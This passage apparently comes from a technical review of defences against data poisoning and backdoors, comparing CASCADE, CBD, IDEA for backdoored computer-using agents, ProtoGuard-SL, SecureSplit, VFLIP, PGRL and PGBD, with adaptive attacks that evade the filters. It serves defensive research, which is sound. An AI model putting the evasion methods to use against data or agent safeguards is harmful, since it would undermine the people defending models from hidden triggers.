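The main test used CC3M, a collection of about 3.3 million captioned images, with nine attacks and a poison rate of 0.5 percent. At the threshold that caught every poisoned pair, CASCADE also flagged 5.79 percent of the clean pairs on average. This rate ranged from 3.2 percent to 15.4 percent and was highest for BadCLIP, which optimises its trigger against image and caption representations together. Finding this threshold requires knowing which pairs are poisoned, so the result measures how well CASCADE ranks the pairs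 and doesn't test the guarantee.

Filtering reduced the average attack success rate from 80.4 to 0.12 percent. ImageNet accuracy was 58.2 percent, compared with 59.7 percent after training on clean data. When Chen and colleagues kept only the pairs the first stage marked as clean, accuracy fell to 30.2 percent, so the second stage recovers a lot of usable data.

They also tested attackers who know the defence and optimise the trigger to make images fit their false captions. In two of the three versions, the attackers also varied the captions' wording. The hardest version raised the share of clean pairs flagged to 11.4 percent, and the attack succeeded 11.0 percent of the time after filtering, compared with 78.7 percent without it. None of the versions used a more direct way to break exchangeability, which is to plant some crude poison as a decoy so that the reference set fills with captions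 unlike those of the real attack. Some related evidence comes from attacks with three target classes at once, where the captions differed by class and the AUC stayed at 0.98 or above.

### Clean references for models and agents

The theorem applies to anything with a score. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) uses it to judge whole models. The defender has a suspect model and a small clean dataset, and trains up to 100 "shadow" models on the clean data to serve as the reference set.

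CBD takes one image from each class, makes 1,024 copies of it with random noise added, and records the share of copies the model assigns to each class. It averages these shares over the images, and the largest average is the model's score. With four classes, each average is about 0.25 in a clean model, because most noisy copies keep their class. In a backdoored model with a small trigger, a triggered image lies close to the clean one, so noise may push many copies into the target class. If this happens to 40 percent of the copies from the other three classes, and all of the target class's own copies stay in it, the target's average is (1 + 3 × 0.4)/4 = 0.55.

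Shadow models aren't exchangeable with a clean model trained on much more data. Xiang and colleagues instead rely on the one-sided condition that shadow models tend to score higher than properly trained clean models, which they observed on four datasets. A clean suspect model's score is therefore unlikely to be unusually high compared with the shadow models' scores, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

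The high shadow scores also make backdoored models harder to detect, so CBD can discard the highest ones. Like trimming in general, this raises the limit on the false alarm rate. If the defender discards a share β of the scores, the limit approaches α + (1 − α)β as the number of shadow models grows, which is 24 percent for α = 0.05 and β = 0.2. On CIFAR-10, this setting raised the detection rate for BadNets from 50 to 75 percent, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 0 to 25 percent. The false alarm rate stayed at 0 on traffic signs and house numbers.

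CBD also guarantees detection for some triggers. Let Δ be the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the test images, measured as a distance between images, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let *R* be the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to the target class after the trigger is added, for the image where this share is lowest, and let *T* be the alarm threshold. CBD is certain to detect the backdoor if

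Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(*R*) − Φ⁻¹(*T*)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 1, *R* = 0.95 and *T* = 0.4, the right-hand side is 1.64 + 0.25, or about 1.9.

The guarantee covers small triggers that survive noise. On CIFAR-10, it covered 98 percent of random triggers of size 0.75 or less, and CBD detected 98 percent. On TinyImageNet, it covered 40 percent, and CBD detected 72 percent. The guarantee does not cover the WaNet attack, because noise easily disrupts its slight warping. CBD also fails to detect this attack.

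*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to computer-using agents, which use an instruction and a screenshot to decide where to click or what to type. The reference items are steps from clean runs. For each step, IDEA measures how much the agent's internal state changes when the instruction changes, and how much it changes when part of the screen is blurred. A step looks suspicious if the instruction has unusually little influence or one region of the screen has an unusually large influence.

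IDEA uses separate data to define its score and to set its threshold. It uses one group of clean steps to describe normal internal states. It uses another to describe the normal influence of instructions and screen regions, and to set a gate that only about 5 percent of clean steps pass. It then sets the alarm threshold using a final group from different apps. The score is already fixed at that point, so the theorem applies to any new clean step that is exchangeable with this final group. ProtoGuard-SL does not separate its data this way. It computes the prototypes and the reference scores from the same embeddings that it tests.

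With α = 0.01, the false alarm rate was between 0.6 and 0.8 percent across five kinds of attack. IDEA detected 97.2 percent of triggered steps on average and 89.8 percent for the hardest attack, a faint pattern over the whole screen. In the worst of 20 random splits of the data, the false alarm rate was 2.3 percent, which is possible because the theorem limits only the average. The false alarms were also concentrated on unusual screens. IDEA flagged about one in seven of the clean steps that passed the gate, so a user who often has such screens could see a false alarm rate far above 1 percent.

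### The highest possible detection rate

Xian and colleagues asked which score catches the most poison for a given false alarm rate. They could answer this only with strong assumptions: clean inputs follow a bell curve with mean zero and covariance Σ, the classifier is linear, and the trigger adds the same vector γ, of known length, to every input. They prove that only one such trigger fits a given backdoored classifier, so a defender who knows the clean distribution can work out γ. The optimal score for an input *Z* is then proportional to

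exp(*Z*ᵀΣ⁻¹*Z* − (*Z* − γ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*Z* − γ)).

The best rule compares how well the input fits the clean data with how well it fits the triggered data. Multiplying out the exponent leaves 2γᵀΣ⁻¹*Z* and a constant, so the rule depends on *Z* only along a single direction that varies with the trigger.

Under these assumptions, the detection rate is Φ(*D* − *z*), where *D* = √(γᵀΣ⁻¹γ) is the size of the trigger relative to the natural variation. Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, and *z* is 2.05 for α = 0.02.

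| Trigger size *D*, in standard deviations | Highest possible detection rate at α = 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 97% |

Even with perfect knowledge of both distributions, a defender would miss more than half the inputs with a trigger of size 2.

In practice the defender knows neither distribution, so Xian and colleagues use the covariance-scaled distance of a representation from the clean mean, which they estimate from 1,000 clean examples. They also pull the covariance matrix towards a simpler one, because the plain estimate is unstable in many dimensions. This score falls short of the optimal rule because it adds up deviations in every direction, including those unrelated to the trigger. With 512 dimensions and the same idealised assumptions, it would catch only about 6 percent of inputs with a trigger of size 4, compared with 97 percent for the optimal rule.

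Real triggers often cause much larger deviations. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the practical score's AUC ranged from 0.92 to 1.0. On traffic signs, the false alarm rate matched its theoretical limit for every attack, but the AUC ranged from 0.99 for several attacks down to 0.76 for SIG and 0.71 for TaCT, which was designed to evade this kind of detector.

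## How well has the method worked in published tests?

No theorem bounds how much poison a prototype filter can miss, so the evidence for ProtoGuard-SL comes from experiments. Shui and colleagues report that attack success fell from about 90 percent to between 3 and 8 percent. It is harder to judge how much the deviation score contributed to that drop, because the default filter discards half of every class and Shui and colleagues don't define their poison rate.

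### The main tests

Shui and colleagues ran their tests on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Bank Marketing (records of a bank's telephone sales campaigns). Four clients each held part of every example, and one of them was malicious. Training lasted 80 rounds, and the malicious client started poisoning in round 20, at a rate of 5 percent. The server filtered with α = 0.5.

The published tests covered three attacks, all clean-label. VILLAIN, by Bai and colleagues, adds a trigger to the malicious client's embeddings of target-class examples. The SplitNN attack, from *Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (2023), replaces these embeddings with a trigger. *BadVFL*, by Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro (2023), puts the trigger into the malicious client's raw data instead.

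ProtoGuard-SL reduced the success rate of these attacks from 89–95 percent to 3–8 percent. The lower rates are close to those of a model without a backdoor, which would also misclassify some images as the target class. If such a model classifies 83 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 2 percent of the other classes' images to the target class.

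Shui and colleagues also ran VILLAIN on CIFAR-10 with two common image networks as the bottom model.

| Defence | Accuracy, ResNet-18 | Attack success, ResNet-18 | Accuracy, VGG-19 | Attack success, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 90% | 83% | 87% |
| Differential privacy | 82% | 77% | 84% | 78% |
| Model pruning | 79% | 62% | 77% | 63% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 82% | 64% | 77% | 59% |
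| VFLIP | 74% | 37% | 68% | 27% |
| ProtoGuard-SL | 88% | 5% | 87% | 4% |

Differential privacy adds noise during training, the two pruning methods switch off parts of the trained top model, and VFLIP checks embeddings when the model makes predictions. ProtoGuard-SL had the lowest attack success with both networks. It also had the highest accuracy, even compared with no defence, which is surprising because it discards half the data.

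### Which parts of the method matter

To see what each part of the method contributes, Shui and colleagues removed one at a time and repeated the VILLAIN attack on CIFAR-10.

| Version of the filter | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6% |
| Without ranking within each class | 23% |
| Without comparison with all classes | 36% |
| Without consistency vectors | 41% |

Comparing an embedding with all the prototypes seems to matter most. Without that comparison, the filter did only slightly better than without any consistency vectors, so similarity to the embedding's own prototype adds little by itself. The gap between 36 and 41 percent may be random variation. When Bai and colleagues ran VILLAIN five times on CIFAR-10 with eight clients, its success rate averaged about two thirds, with a standard deviation of almost 5 points. The drop to 6 percent is much too large to come from such variation.

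### The removal level and the poison rate

The results depend heavily on α. The next table shows each attack's success rate at four settings of α, along with the range of accuracies across the three attacks. The second column assumes a full CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images.

| α | Removed per class | VILLAIN | SplitNN | BadVFL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,499 | 68% | 69% | 46% | 74–82% |
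| 0.5 | 2,499 | 6% | 5% | 3% | 83–85% |
| 0.7 | 3,499 | 5% | 7% | 4% | 82–83% |
| 0.9 | 4,499 | 9% | 4% | 3% | 52–57% |

At α = 0.9 the filter keeps only a tenth of each class, so low accuracy is expected. The sharp drop in attack success between α = 0.3 and α = 0.5 is more interesting, but how to interpret it depends on what the 5 percent poison rate is a percentage of.

Related papers define the poisoning rate in two ways. Bai and colleagues divide the number of poisoned embeddings by all the embeddings that the malicious client submits. Dou and colleagues divide by all training embeddings, which gives the same rate when there is one malicious client. Naseri and colleagues instead divide by the size of the target class. Cho and colleagues probably do too, because they test rates of up to 90 percent, and a clean-label attack on ten equal classes can't poison more than 10 percent of the whole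 set.

If Shui and colleagues mean 5 percent of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, and all the poison carries the target label, then 2,500 of that class's 5,000 images are poisoned. At α = 0.3 the filter removes 1,499 images from the class, so even a perfect ranking leaves 1,001 poisoned images, about 29 percent of those remaining in the class. The high attack success at this setting would then result from the limit on how many images the filter removes, and would not be evidence about the quality of the deviation score.

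The low attack success at α = 0.5 would be harder to explain. With half the class poisoned, the medians are at their breakdown point, and there is no clear reason for poisoned images to score higher than clean ones. But the attacker may poison less than half the class, because it has to guess the labels. In a four-client test on CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues found that about 91 percent of the images their attacker had assigned to the target class belonged to it. At that accuracy, about 2,280 of the 2,500 poisoned images would be in the target class, making up 46 percent of it. The medians would still lie within the range of the clean values, though as high as their 92nd percentile in the worst case. A filter with α = 0.5 could then remove all the poisoned images from the class, while one with α = 0.3 would leave about 780.

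If the 5 percent refers to the target class, only 250 images are poisoned, and at α = 0.3 the filter removes six times that many images from the class. VILLAIN still succeeded 68 percent of the time, so some poisoned images must have scored below the top 30 percent. If they had all scored within it, the filter would have removed them and the attack should have failed.

The filter need not have missed most of the poison for the attack to succeed. Naseri and colleagues poisoned 1 percent of the target class on CIFAR-10, or 50 images, and their attack still succeeded 61 percent of the time. Their attacker held half of every image, which is easier than holding a quarter. Even so, if a filter catches 200 of 250 poisoned images, the remaining 50 may be enough for a working backdoor. The poisoned images that were missed at α = 0.3 but caught at 0.5 would have scored only slightly above the middle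 of the class, where there are many ordinary images.

Independent evidence is mixed on how far VILLAIN's poisoned embeddings stand out. In *FILTER*, Hu, Chen and Wang (2026) plotted a batch of CIFAR-10 embeddings from two clients and found the poisoned ones close to clean ones with the same label. They concluded that a server could hardly tell them apart by embeddings alone, so their defence also uses the loss on each example. In *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues argue that the trigger separates poisoned and clean embeddings enough for a standard clustering algorithm to find the two groups. The *FILTER* plot is consistent with some poisoned embeddings having middling scores, but it reduces the embeddings to two dimensions, which can hide differences that a comparison with ten prototypes would reveal.

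Both definitions therefore fit the results, but they lead to different conclusions about the method. If the rate is a share of the whole set, the score may rank poison very well, and α = 0.3 was too low for the amount of poison. If it is a share of the target class, the score ranks some of the poison poorly, and the filter catches that poison only because it discards so much data. The first definition seems slightly more likely because VILLAIN and SecureSplit, two of the closest predecessors, both use it.

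### The comparison with VFLIP

VFLIP does not remove anything from the training data. It relies on a mismatch that appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor. During clean-label poisoning, the trigger always accompanies target-class embeddings from the other clients. At test time, the attacker might add it to its part of a ship while the other clients send ordinary ship embeddings. VFLIP looks for such disagreements:

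1. After training, the server trains an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, on the embeddings from the last round. It learns to predict one client's embedding from those of the others.
2. For each new example, the server predicts every client's embedding from each other client's embedding separately and measures the errors.
3. An error above a threshold counts as a vote against the client whose embedding the server was predicting. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean error on the training embeddings.
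4. The server discards an embedding if the votes against it exceed half the number of clients. With four clients this takes three votes, so all the others must disagree with it.
5. The autoencoder reconstructs the full set of embeddings from those that remain, and the top model classifies the result.

The last step also weakens triggers that are too small for the vote to catch.

VFLIP's results against VILLAIN on CIFAR-10 vary a lot between papers, although all of these tests used four clients with one attacker.

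| Test | Accuracy without and with VFLIP | Attack success without and with VFLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, VGG-19 | 77%, 75% | 87%, 3% |
| Dou and colleagues | 84%, 76% | 76%, 17% |
| Shui and colleagues, VGG-19 | 83%, 68% | 87%, 27% |
| Shui and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 86%, 74% | 90%, 37% |

In the main comparison by Shui and colleagues, the attack succeeded about 35 percent of the time against VFLIP, whereas Cho and colleagues reported 3 percent. The choice of bottom model can't fully explain the difference, because Cho and colleagues also used VGG-19. The amount of poison can't fully explain it either. Their 3 percent figure was for a poisoning budget of 10 percent, and the attack still succeeded only 2.8 percent of the time when the budget was 50 percent and the attacker knew the labels.

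VFLIP's results may differ between papers because the autoencoder in the tests of Shui and colleagues reconstructed embeddings badly. VFLIP lowered accuracy by about 2 points in its own paper but by 15 points in their tests, which used the same type of bottom model. Cho and colleagues found that the autoencoder's training matters a great deal. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, accuracy fell from above 70 percent to between 25 and 41 percent when they trained it only to predict one embedding from all the others together. Settings that worked in one experiment may therefore have failed in another.

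VFLIP at its best is thus about as effective against VILLAIN as ProtoGuard-SL, so the large gap in the comparison by Shui and colleagues is weak evidence that prototypes are the better approach. (Cho and colleagues also report results for BadVFL, but this is a different attack with the same name, by Xuan and colleagues.) The two defences could in principle work together, since one filters the training data and the other checks new inputs.

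### SecureSplit at a 1 percent poison rate

Dou and colleagues define their poison rate clearly. Their default of 1 percent amounts to at most a tenth of the target class on CIFAR-10. They trained for 120 rounds and started poisoning in round 80. They tested the attacks that Shui and colleagues used, an older attack by Fu and colleagues, and an adaptive attack of their own. In the adaptive attack, the attacker knows how SecureSplit works and looks for the strongest trigger that will pass the filter.

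| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Attack success without and with SecureSplit | Accuracy without and with SecureSplit |
|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 76%, 6% | 84%, 85% |
| Fu | 72%, 5% | 82%, 85% |
| BadVFL | 47%, 4% | 80%, 85% |
| SplitNN | 72%, 7% | 83%, 83% |
| Adaptive | 79%, 8% | 83%, 87% |

On three other image datasets, attack success was between 2 and 9 percent with SecureSplit, which doesn't use class prototypes. These figures are similar to those for ProtoGuard-SL, so low attack success in split learning doesn't require prototypes.

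With three malicious clients out of eight, the adaptive attack succeeded 14 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 7 percent for the other attacks. Dou and colleagues report accuracy and attack success but no detection rates, so it is unclear why the adaptive attack usually failed. The attacker may have calculated the radius correctly, so that its poisoned embeddings passed the filter and stayed in the training data, but a trigger small enough to pass was too weak to plant a backdoor. Or the attacker may have misjudged the radius, which the server recalculates every round, and the filter caught the poisoned embeddings.

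Dou and colleagues also raised the poison rate to as much as 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and reported that attack success stayed below 10 percent. If all the poison at that rate had the target label, every image in the target class would be poisoned. A perfect filter would then have left the model with no examples of that class for the last 40 rounds. The attack success rate can't show this loss, since it is zero for a model that never predicts the target class.

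### Would removing a random half do as well?

Shui and colleagues do not report testing ProtoGuard-SL against an obvious control, discarding a random half of the data, but two other results suggest that the control would do much worse.

The VILLAIN attack still succeeded 23 to 41 percent of the time against a set of reduced filters, each of which discarded about half the data if it also used α = 0.5. Dou and colleagues tested simplified versions of SecureSplit that keep only the half of the embeddings nearest the median. On CIFAR-10, applying this rule to the original embeddings reduced VILLAIN's success only from 76 to 61 percent, while applying it to the transformed embeddings reduced it to 4 percent. Both versions removed the same share of the data, so the difference comes from which half they removed.

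Random removal also leaves the poisoned share of the class roughly unchanged, because it discards clean and poisoned examples in equal proportion. If the target class had 250 poisoned images, removing half at random would leave about 125, still more than the 50 with which Naseri and colleagues planted a fairly effective backdoor. The deviation score therefore probably accounts for much of the method's effect. A direct test of how much would require only another training run.

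### Why accuracy might rise

ProtoGuard-SL raised accuracy under the VILLAIN attack from 86 to 88 percent with ResNet-18 and from 83 to 87 percent with VGG-19. The simplified versions of SecureSplit that kept half the data lowered accuracy under the same attack, from 84 percent without a defence to between 78 and 82 percent.

Removing poison can itself improve accuracy. In the tests of Naseri and colleagues on CIFAR-10, BadVFL lowered accuracy more as the attacker poisoned more of the target class:

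| Share of the target class poisoned | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81% | – |
| 1% | 81% | 61% |
| 5% | 80% | 72% |
| 10% | 77% | 85% |
| 50% | 70% | 93% |

A filter that removed the poison in Shui and colleagues' experiments could plausibly recover 4 points of accuracy if half the target class was poisoned, or about 1 point if only 5 percent was. VILLAIN probably does less damage than BadVFL, though. Bai and colleagues found that VILLAIN lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1 to 2 points when 1 percent of all embeddings were poisoned.

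The loss of clean data may also be smaller than it sounds. SecureSplit filters the embeddings again in every round, and if ProtoGuard-SL does the same, an image discarded in one round can return in the next. Over 80 rounds, the model might learn from far more than half of the images. The filter would most often discard images that resemble another class, and leaving them out could make early training easier. This is speculative, and discarding difficult images can also do harm, as it did with the frozen-network filter of Lin and colleagues.

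A rise of 2 to 4 points may also be partly due to chance, because Shui and colleagues report each accuracy as a single number without a measure of spread. Under VILLAIN, accuracy was 74 percent when the filter removed 30 percent of the data and 83 percent when it removed half. Leftover poison doesn't easily explain the 74 percent, because ResNet-18 and VGG-19 reached 83 percent or more with all the poison in place.

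Accuracies from different papers are even less comparable. Dou and colleagues report 84 percent on CIFAR-10 without a defence, using four-layer fully connected bottom models, which treat a picture as a list of numbers and usually do worse on photographs than networks designed for images. Yet Cho and colleagues reached only 77 percent and Bai and colleagues about 71 percent with image networks and the same number of clients.

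Shui and colleagues don't report a run of ProtoGuard-SL on unpoisoned data, which would help separate some of these explanations. If accuracy still rose, removing poison could not be the reason. If it fell, the drop would show how much accuracy an organisation loses by using the filter when it is not under attack, which is presumably the usual situation.

### Detection rates and attacks on the score

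Shui and colleagues don't report true or false positive rates either. The fixed quota puts the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 close to 50 percent at the default setting. The true positive rate can't be worked out from the quota, but it would help settle the question about the poison rate. If 2,500 images in the target class were poisoned, a filter with α = 0.3 could catch at most 60 percent of them, so a true positive rate above 60 percent would mean that fewer than 2,500 were poisoned.

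Finally, no attack in the paper targets the deviation score. VILLAIN, SplitNN and BadVFL all date from 2023, almost three years before ProtoGuard-SL, so none was built to keep an embedding's similarities to the prototypes close to the typical pattern of its class. The adaptive attack of Dou and colleagues wouldn't test this either. It controls the distance from a single median after SecureSplit has transformed the embeddings, and a trigger that keeps this distance small can still change the cosine similarities that ProtoGuard-SL measures.

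## What do a few verified clean examples add?

ProtoGuard-SL computes its prototypes from suspect data, so enough poison in one class can distort them. A defender who has a few images known to be clean can avoid this. Guo and colleagues use ten per class in Prototype-Guided Robust Learning (PGRL), which trains a model on the poisoned dataset and looks for poison during training.

Ten clean images per class are too few to calibrate a conformal filter, because no p-value could fall below 1/11, or about 9 percent. PGRL instead uses the clean images as reference points, and it doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms.

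### Label agreement and distance

PGRL first trains the model for five passes on only the 100 clean CIFAR-10 images. It then trains for fifty passes on the whole dataset and applies two tests during those passes.

The agreement test compares each image's representation with the ten class prototypes, which are means of the clean images' representations. The class of the best-matching prototype becomes the image's pseudo-label. If this differs from the label in the dataset, PGRL leaves the image out of that training step. For example, a ship labelled "aeroplane" should fail the test. To make the pseudo-label more reliable, PGRL takes a majority vote over six randomly altered copies of the image.

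The distance test uses an earlier layer with 2,048 dimensions, which UMAP reduces to ten. It measures the distance *d* from an image to the nearest clean image with the same label and converts it to a closeness *q* proportional to exp(−*d*²/2). Because the test uses individual clean images rather than their mean, it works for classes with distinct subgroups as long as the clean images include every subgroup.

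### Spreading the pseudo-labels

Early in training, the network may place nearly all images close to one prototype. The agreement test would then accept only images labeled with that prototype's class, and the network would learn nothing about the other classes. PGRL prevents this with optimal transport, a method for matching two sets under fixed totals. In the invented example below, all four images are most similar to prototype 1, but the method must assign two images to each class.

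| Image | Cosine with prototype 1 | Cosine with prototype 2 | Difference | Nearest prototype | Balanced assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |

C and D go to class 2 because they lose the least similarity by moving. In general, let A_ij be the probability that image *i* in a batch of *n* belongs to class *j*. Each image's probabilities must add up to 1, and each class's must add up to *n*/*C*. Among all tables of probabilities that meet these conditions, PGRL chooses the one that maximises

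Σ A_ij cos_ij − 0.05 Σ A_ij log A_ij,

where cos_ij is the cosine between image *i* and prototype *j*. The last term favours less extreme probabilities. The pseudo-label is the class with the highest probability.

Without optimal transport, attack success rose from 1 to 99 percent and accuracy fell from 92 to 16 percent, probably because the model was broken rather than successfully backdoored. The method flagged 88 percent of the clean images and only 6 percent of the poisoned ones, roughly as expected if it kept the images with the target label and rejected the rest. A model trained on the kept images would assign almost everything to the target class, with or without a trigger.

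Equal class totals suit CIFAR-10, and dirty-label poison doesn't change that, because a mislabelled image of a ship still shows a ship. For very unbalanced datasets, Guo and colleagues suggest using the observed label frequencies instead. However, an attacker can influence these, since adding 2,500 false "aeroplane" labels would let 2,500 more images be assigned to the aeroplane class.

### Unlearning the suspects

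The distance test gives each image a weight *w*. If *q* is above a cut-off *t*, the weight is 1. Otherwise it is

*w* = 2(*q* − *q*_min)/(*t* − *q*_min) − 1,

where *q*_min is the lowest closeness in the dataset. Guo and colleagues set *t* so that 90 percent of images have full weight. If the cut-off corresponds to a distance of 1 and *q*_min is close to zero, the weights are as follows:

| Distance to nearest clean image | Weight |
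|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.07 |
| 2 | −0.55 |
| 3 | −0.96 |

PGRL multiplies each image's loss by the image's weight. Training normally lowers the loss, but a negative weight makes training raise it, so the model becomes less likely to predict the image's label in the dataset. Guo and colleagues call this unlearning. It stops when the model no longer predicts that label, because the loss has no upper limit and training could otherwise keep raising it. Only removing a poisoned image would leave whatever the model had already learned from it. However, the model also unlearns clean images that the test flags by mistake.

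The 90 percent rule limits this damage because the distance test can flag at most about a tenth of the training set. This limit covers all classes together, unlike ProtoGuard-SL's quota, so most of the suspect examples can come from the one class that contains poison.

### Why the tests complement each other

The agreement test works when the network learns the backdoor slowly. After the warm-up on clean images, the network classifies images by their content, though not very accurately. As it improves, it recognises more of the mislabelled ships as ships, and the test leaves them out. But if the network learns the trigger quickly, the poisoned images move to the target prototype early and pass the test.

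Cover samples, which are images that contain the trigger but keep their true label, slow the network's learning of the backdoor. They train the network to ignore the trigger, while the poisoned images train it to respond to it. Guo and colleagues checked this explanation by adding cover samples to an ordinary corner-pattern attack. When they used the agreement test alone, the trained model was backdoored if the attack had no cover samples and clean if it did.

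The distance test works only when poisoned images are far from clean ones, which they tend to be when the network has learned a strong response to the trigger. It can also catch clean-label poison, which the agreement test can't detect because the image content matches the label.

The table below gives the true and false positive rates on CIFAR-10, in percent, at poison rates of 5 and 0.3 percent. The blended attack, by Qi and colleagues, changes labels and uses cover samples. The frequency attack is clean-label and adds a faint high-frequency pattern.

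| Defence | Corner, 5% | Corner, 0.3% | Blended, 5% | Blended, 0.3% | Frequency, 5% | Frequency, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 95 / 1 | 2 / 5 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 | 93 / 1 | 1 / 5 |
| PIPD | 95 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| ASD | 100 / 47 | 12 / 50 | 39 / 51 | 33 / 50 | 91 / 49 | 62 / 49 |
| DBD | 99 / 47 | 100 / 49 | 97 / 47 | 100 / 50 | 30 / 51 | 64 / 49 |
| EBD | 100 / 8 | 100 / 7 | 29 / 27 | 21 / 19 | 30 / 18 | 91 / 80 |
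| CT | 100 / 23 | 100 / 41 | 91 / 62 | 64 / 69 | 100 / 56 | 73 / 67 |
| VaB | 100 / 19 | 65 / 36 | 5 / 25 | 8 / 45 | 100 / 41 | 100 / 48 |
| Agreement test | 1 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 98 / 2 | 95 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Distance test | 98 / 2 | 99 / 1 | 99 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 91 / 2 | 97 / 2 |
| PGRL (both) | 99 / 2 | 100 / 3 | 96 / 3 | 86 / 2 | 93 / 3 | 93 / 3 |

The eighth competitor, CBD, has no detection step. ABL, PIPD and ASD assume that a network learns poisoned images before clean ones, and they fail when cover samples or a low poison rate make the network learn the backdoor later.

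The distance test found 99 percent of the blended poison at the 5 percent rate, although Guo and colleagues say it performs poorly with cover samples. It failed only at the 0.3 percent rate, where it found 7 percent of the poison. The distance test is therefore nearly sufficient by itself, and the agreement test makes up for its failure in one case out of six. In that case, the combination did worse than the agreement test alone (86 against 95 percent), although attack success stayed below 2 percent in all six.

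The frequency attack at 5 percent provides the best evidence that clean references help. Half of the target class was poisoned, so a median computed from suspect data would break down, but the distance test still caught 91 percent of the poisoned examples.

The comparison with other defences is somewhat uneven, since Guo and colleagues describe only ASD and CT as using clean images. CT, a method by Qi and colleagues, also needs more of them. With 2,000 clean images, it detected nearly all the poisoned data with almost no false positives, but with 100 it flagged 23 to 69 percent of the clean data as poisoned.

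PGRL also worked on 540,000 images from ImageNet. It reduced the success rate of the corner-pattern attack from 97 to 1 percent, while accuracy fell from 67 to 66 percent. Training took 17.1 hours instead of 15.6.

### How few clean images are enough?

With one clean image per class instead of ten, PGRL still found 99 percent of the poison, but false positives rose from 2 to 7 percent and accuracy fell from 92 to 87 percent. Reducing the altered copies of each image from six to one had a larger effect, raising false positives to 31 percent and lowering accuracy to 67 percent.

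Guo and colleagues ran these tests only on the corner pattern at the 5 percent rate, which the distance test detects easily. The results don't show whether one image per class would be enough against the blended attack at 0.3 percent, where detection depends on accurate pseudo-labels.

### An attack on PGRL itself

An attacker who knows both tests might try a clean-label attack, which the agreement test can't detect, and add cover samples to make the poisoned images harder to separate. Guo and colleagues tried this with the frequency attack, but the cover samples kept the network from learning the trigger. Without them, the attack succeeded 69 percent of the time at the 0.3 percent rate and 99 percent at 5 percent. With them, it succeeded 2 percent of the time at both rates.

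They then trained a generator, a network that produces the trigger, in two alternating steps:

1. PGRL trains a model on data that include target-class images altered by the current generator.
2. The generator changes so that altered images of every class, including the target class, end up close to the average representation of the target class in that model.

This hides the poison from the distance test for target-class images and makes the trigger effective for the other classes. The next table gives the attack success rates.

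| Training method | No poison in the training data | 5% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63% | 71% |
| PGRL | 64% | 66% |

The attack beats PGRL, but it hardly depends on the poisoned data. Its generator makes a change to the image that fools even a model trained on clean data, so the change is an adversarial example rather than a backdoor, and no filter for training data could prevent it.

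This also makes the experiment a weak test of PGRL's defences against real backdoors. The generator's objective didn't require the trigger to depend on poisoning, so the generator could learn a trigger that also works on a clean model, which is easier. A more informative experiment would penalise such triggers and report how many poisoned images pass each test.

### Repairing a model instead of finding the poison

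Clean examples can also help a defender who already has a backdoored model. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) presents PGBD, which uses prototypes to retrain such a model briefly. PGBD does not identify poisoned examples. It needs clean data equal to about 5 percent of the training set (2,500 images for CIFAR-10), which is more than PGRL needs.

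PGBD computes a prototype P_c for every class from the clean data and uses an older tool, Neural Cleanse, to infer the target class *t* from the model. The vector V_c = P_t − P_c points from class *c* to the target class. Amula and colleagues found that in the last convolutional layer, this vector is close to the direction in which a real trigger moves images.

For a clean image of class *c* with representation *f*, the squared distance to its prototype is ‖*f* − P_c‖², and the gradient of this distance points from the prototype to the image. PGBD adds a penalty to the ordinary loss equal to 10 times the cosine between this gradient and V_c. Suppose the image's own prototype is at (0, 0) and the target prototype is at (4, 0), so V_c points from the first to the second. An image at (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 and a penalty of 7.1, while an image at (−1, 1), which is further from the target,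 has a penalty of −7.1. Retraining therefore discourages movement towards the target class, even if the defender has never seen the trigger.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy before and after | Attack success before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 92%, 91% | 89%, 1% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 93%, 84% | 100%, 7% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 90%, 89% | 98%, 2% |
| Celebrity faces, sunglasses as trigger | 93%, 72% | 86%, 5% |
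| Celebrity faces, tattoo as trigger | 78%, 87% | 72%, 2% |
| TinyImageNet, BadNets | 57%, 48% | 95%, 18% |

Attack success fell sharply in every case, but the loss of accuracy varied widely. Amula and colleagues rank defences by a score that gives equal weight to the share of accuracy kept and the share of attack success removed. On the sunglasses attack, PGBD scores 0.86 and FT-SAM, another defence, scores 0.83. FT-SAM left an attack success rate of 26 percent but kept accuracy at 89 percent, so the better choice depends on how likely an attack is.

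PGBD also relies on a large image network, trained on other data, to help compute the directions. Without this network, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 after repair was 77 percent instead of 87 percent, according to an appendix to the preprint *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025).

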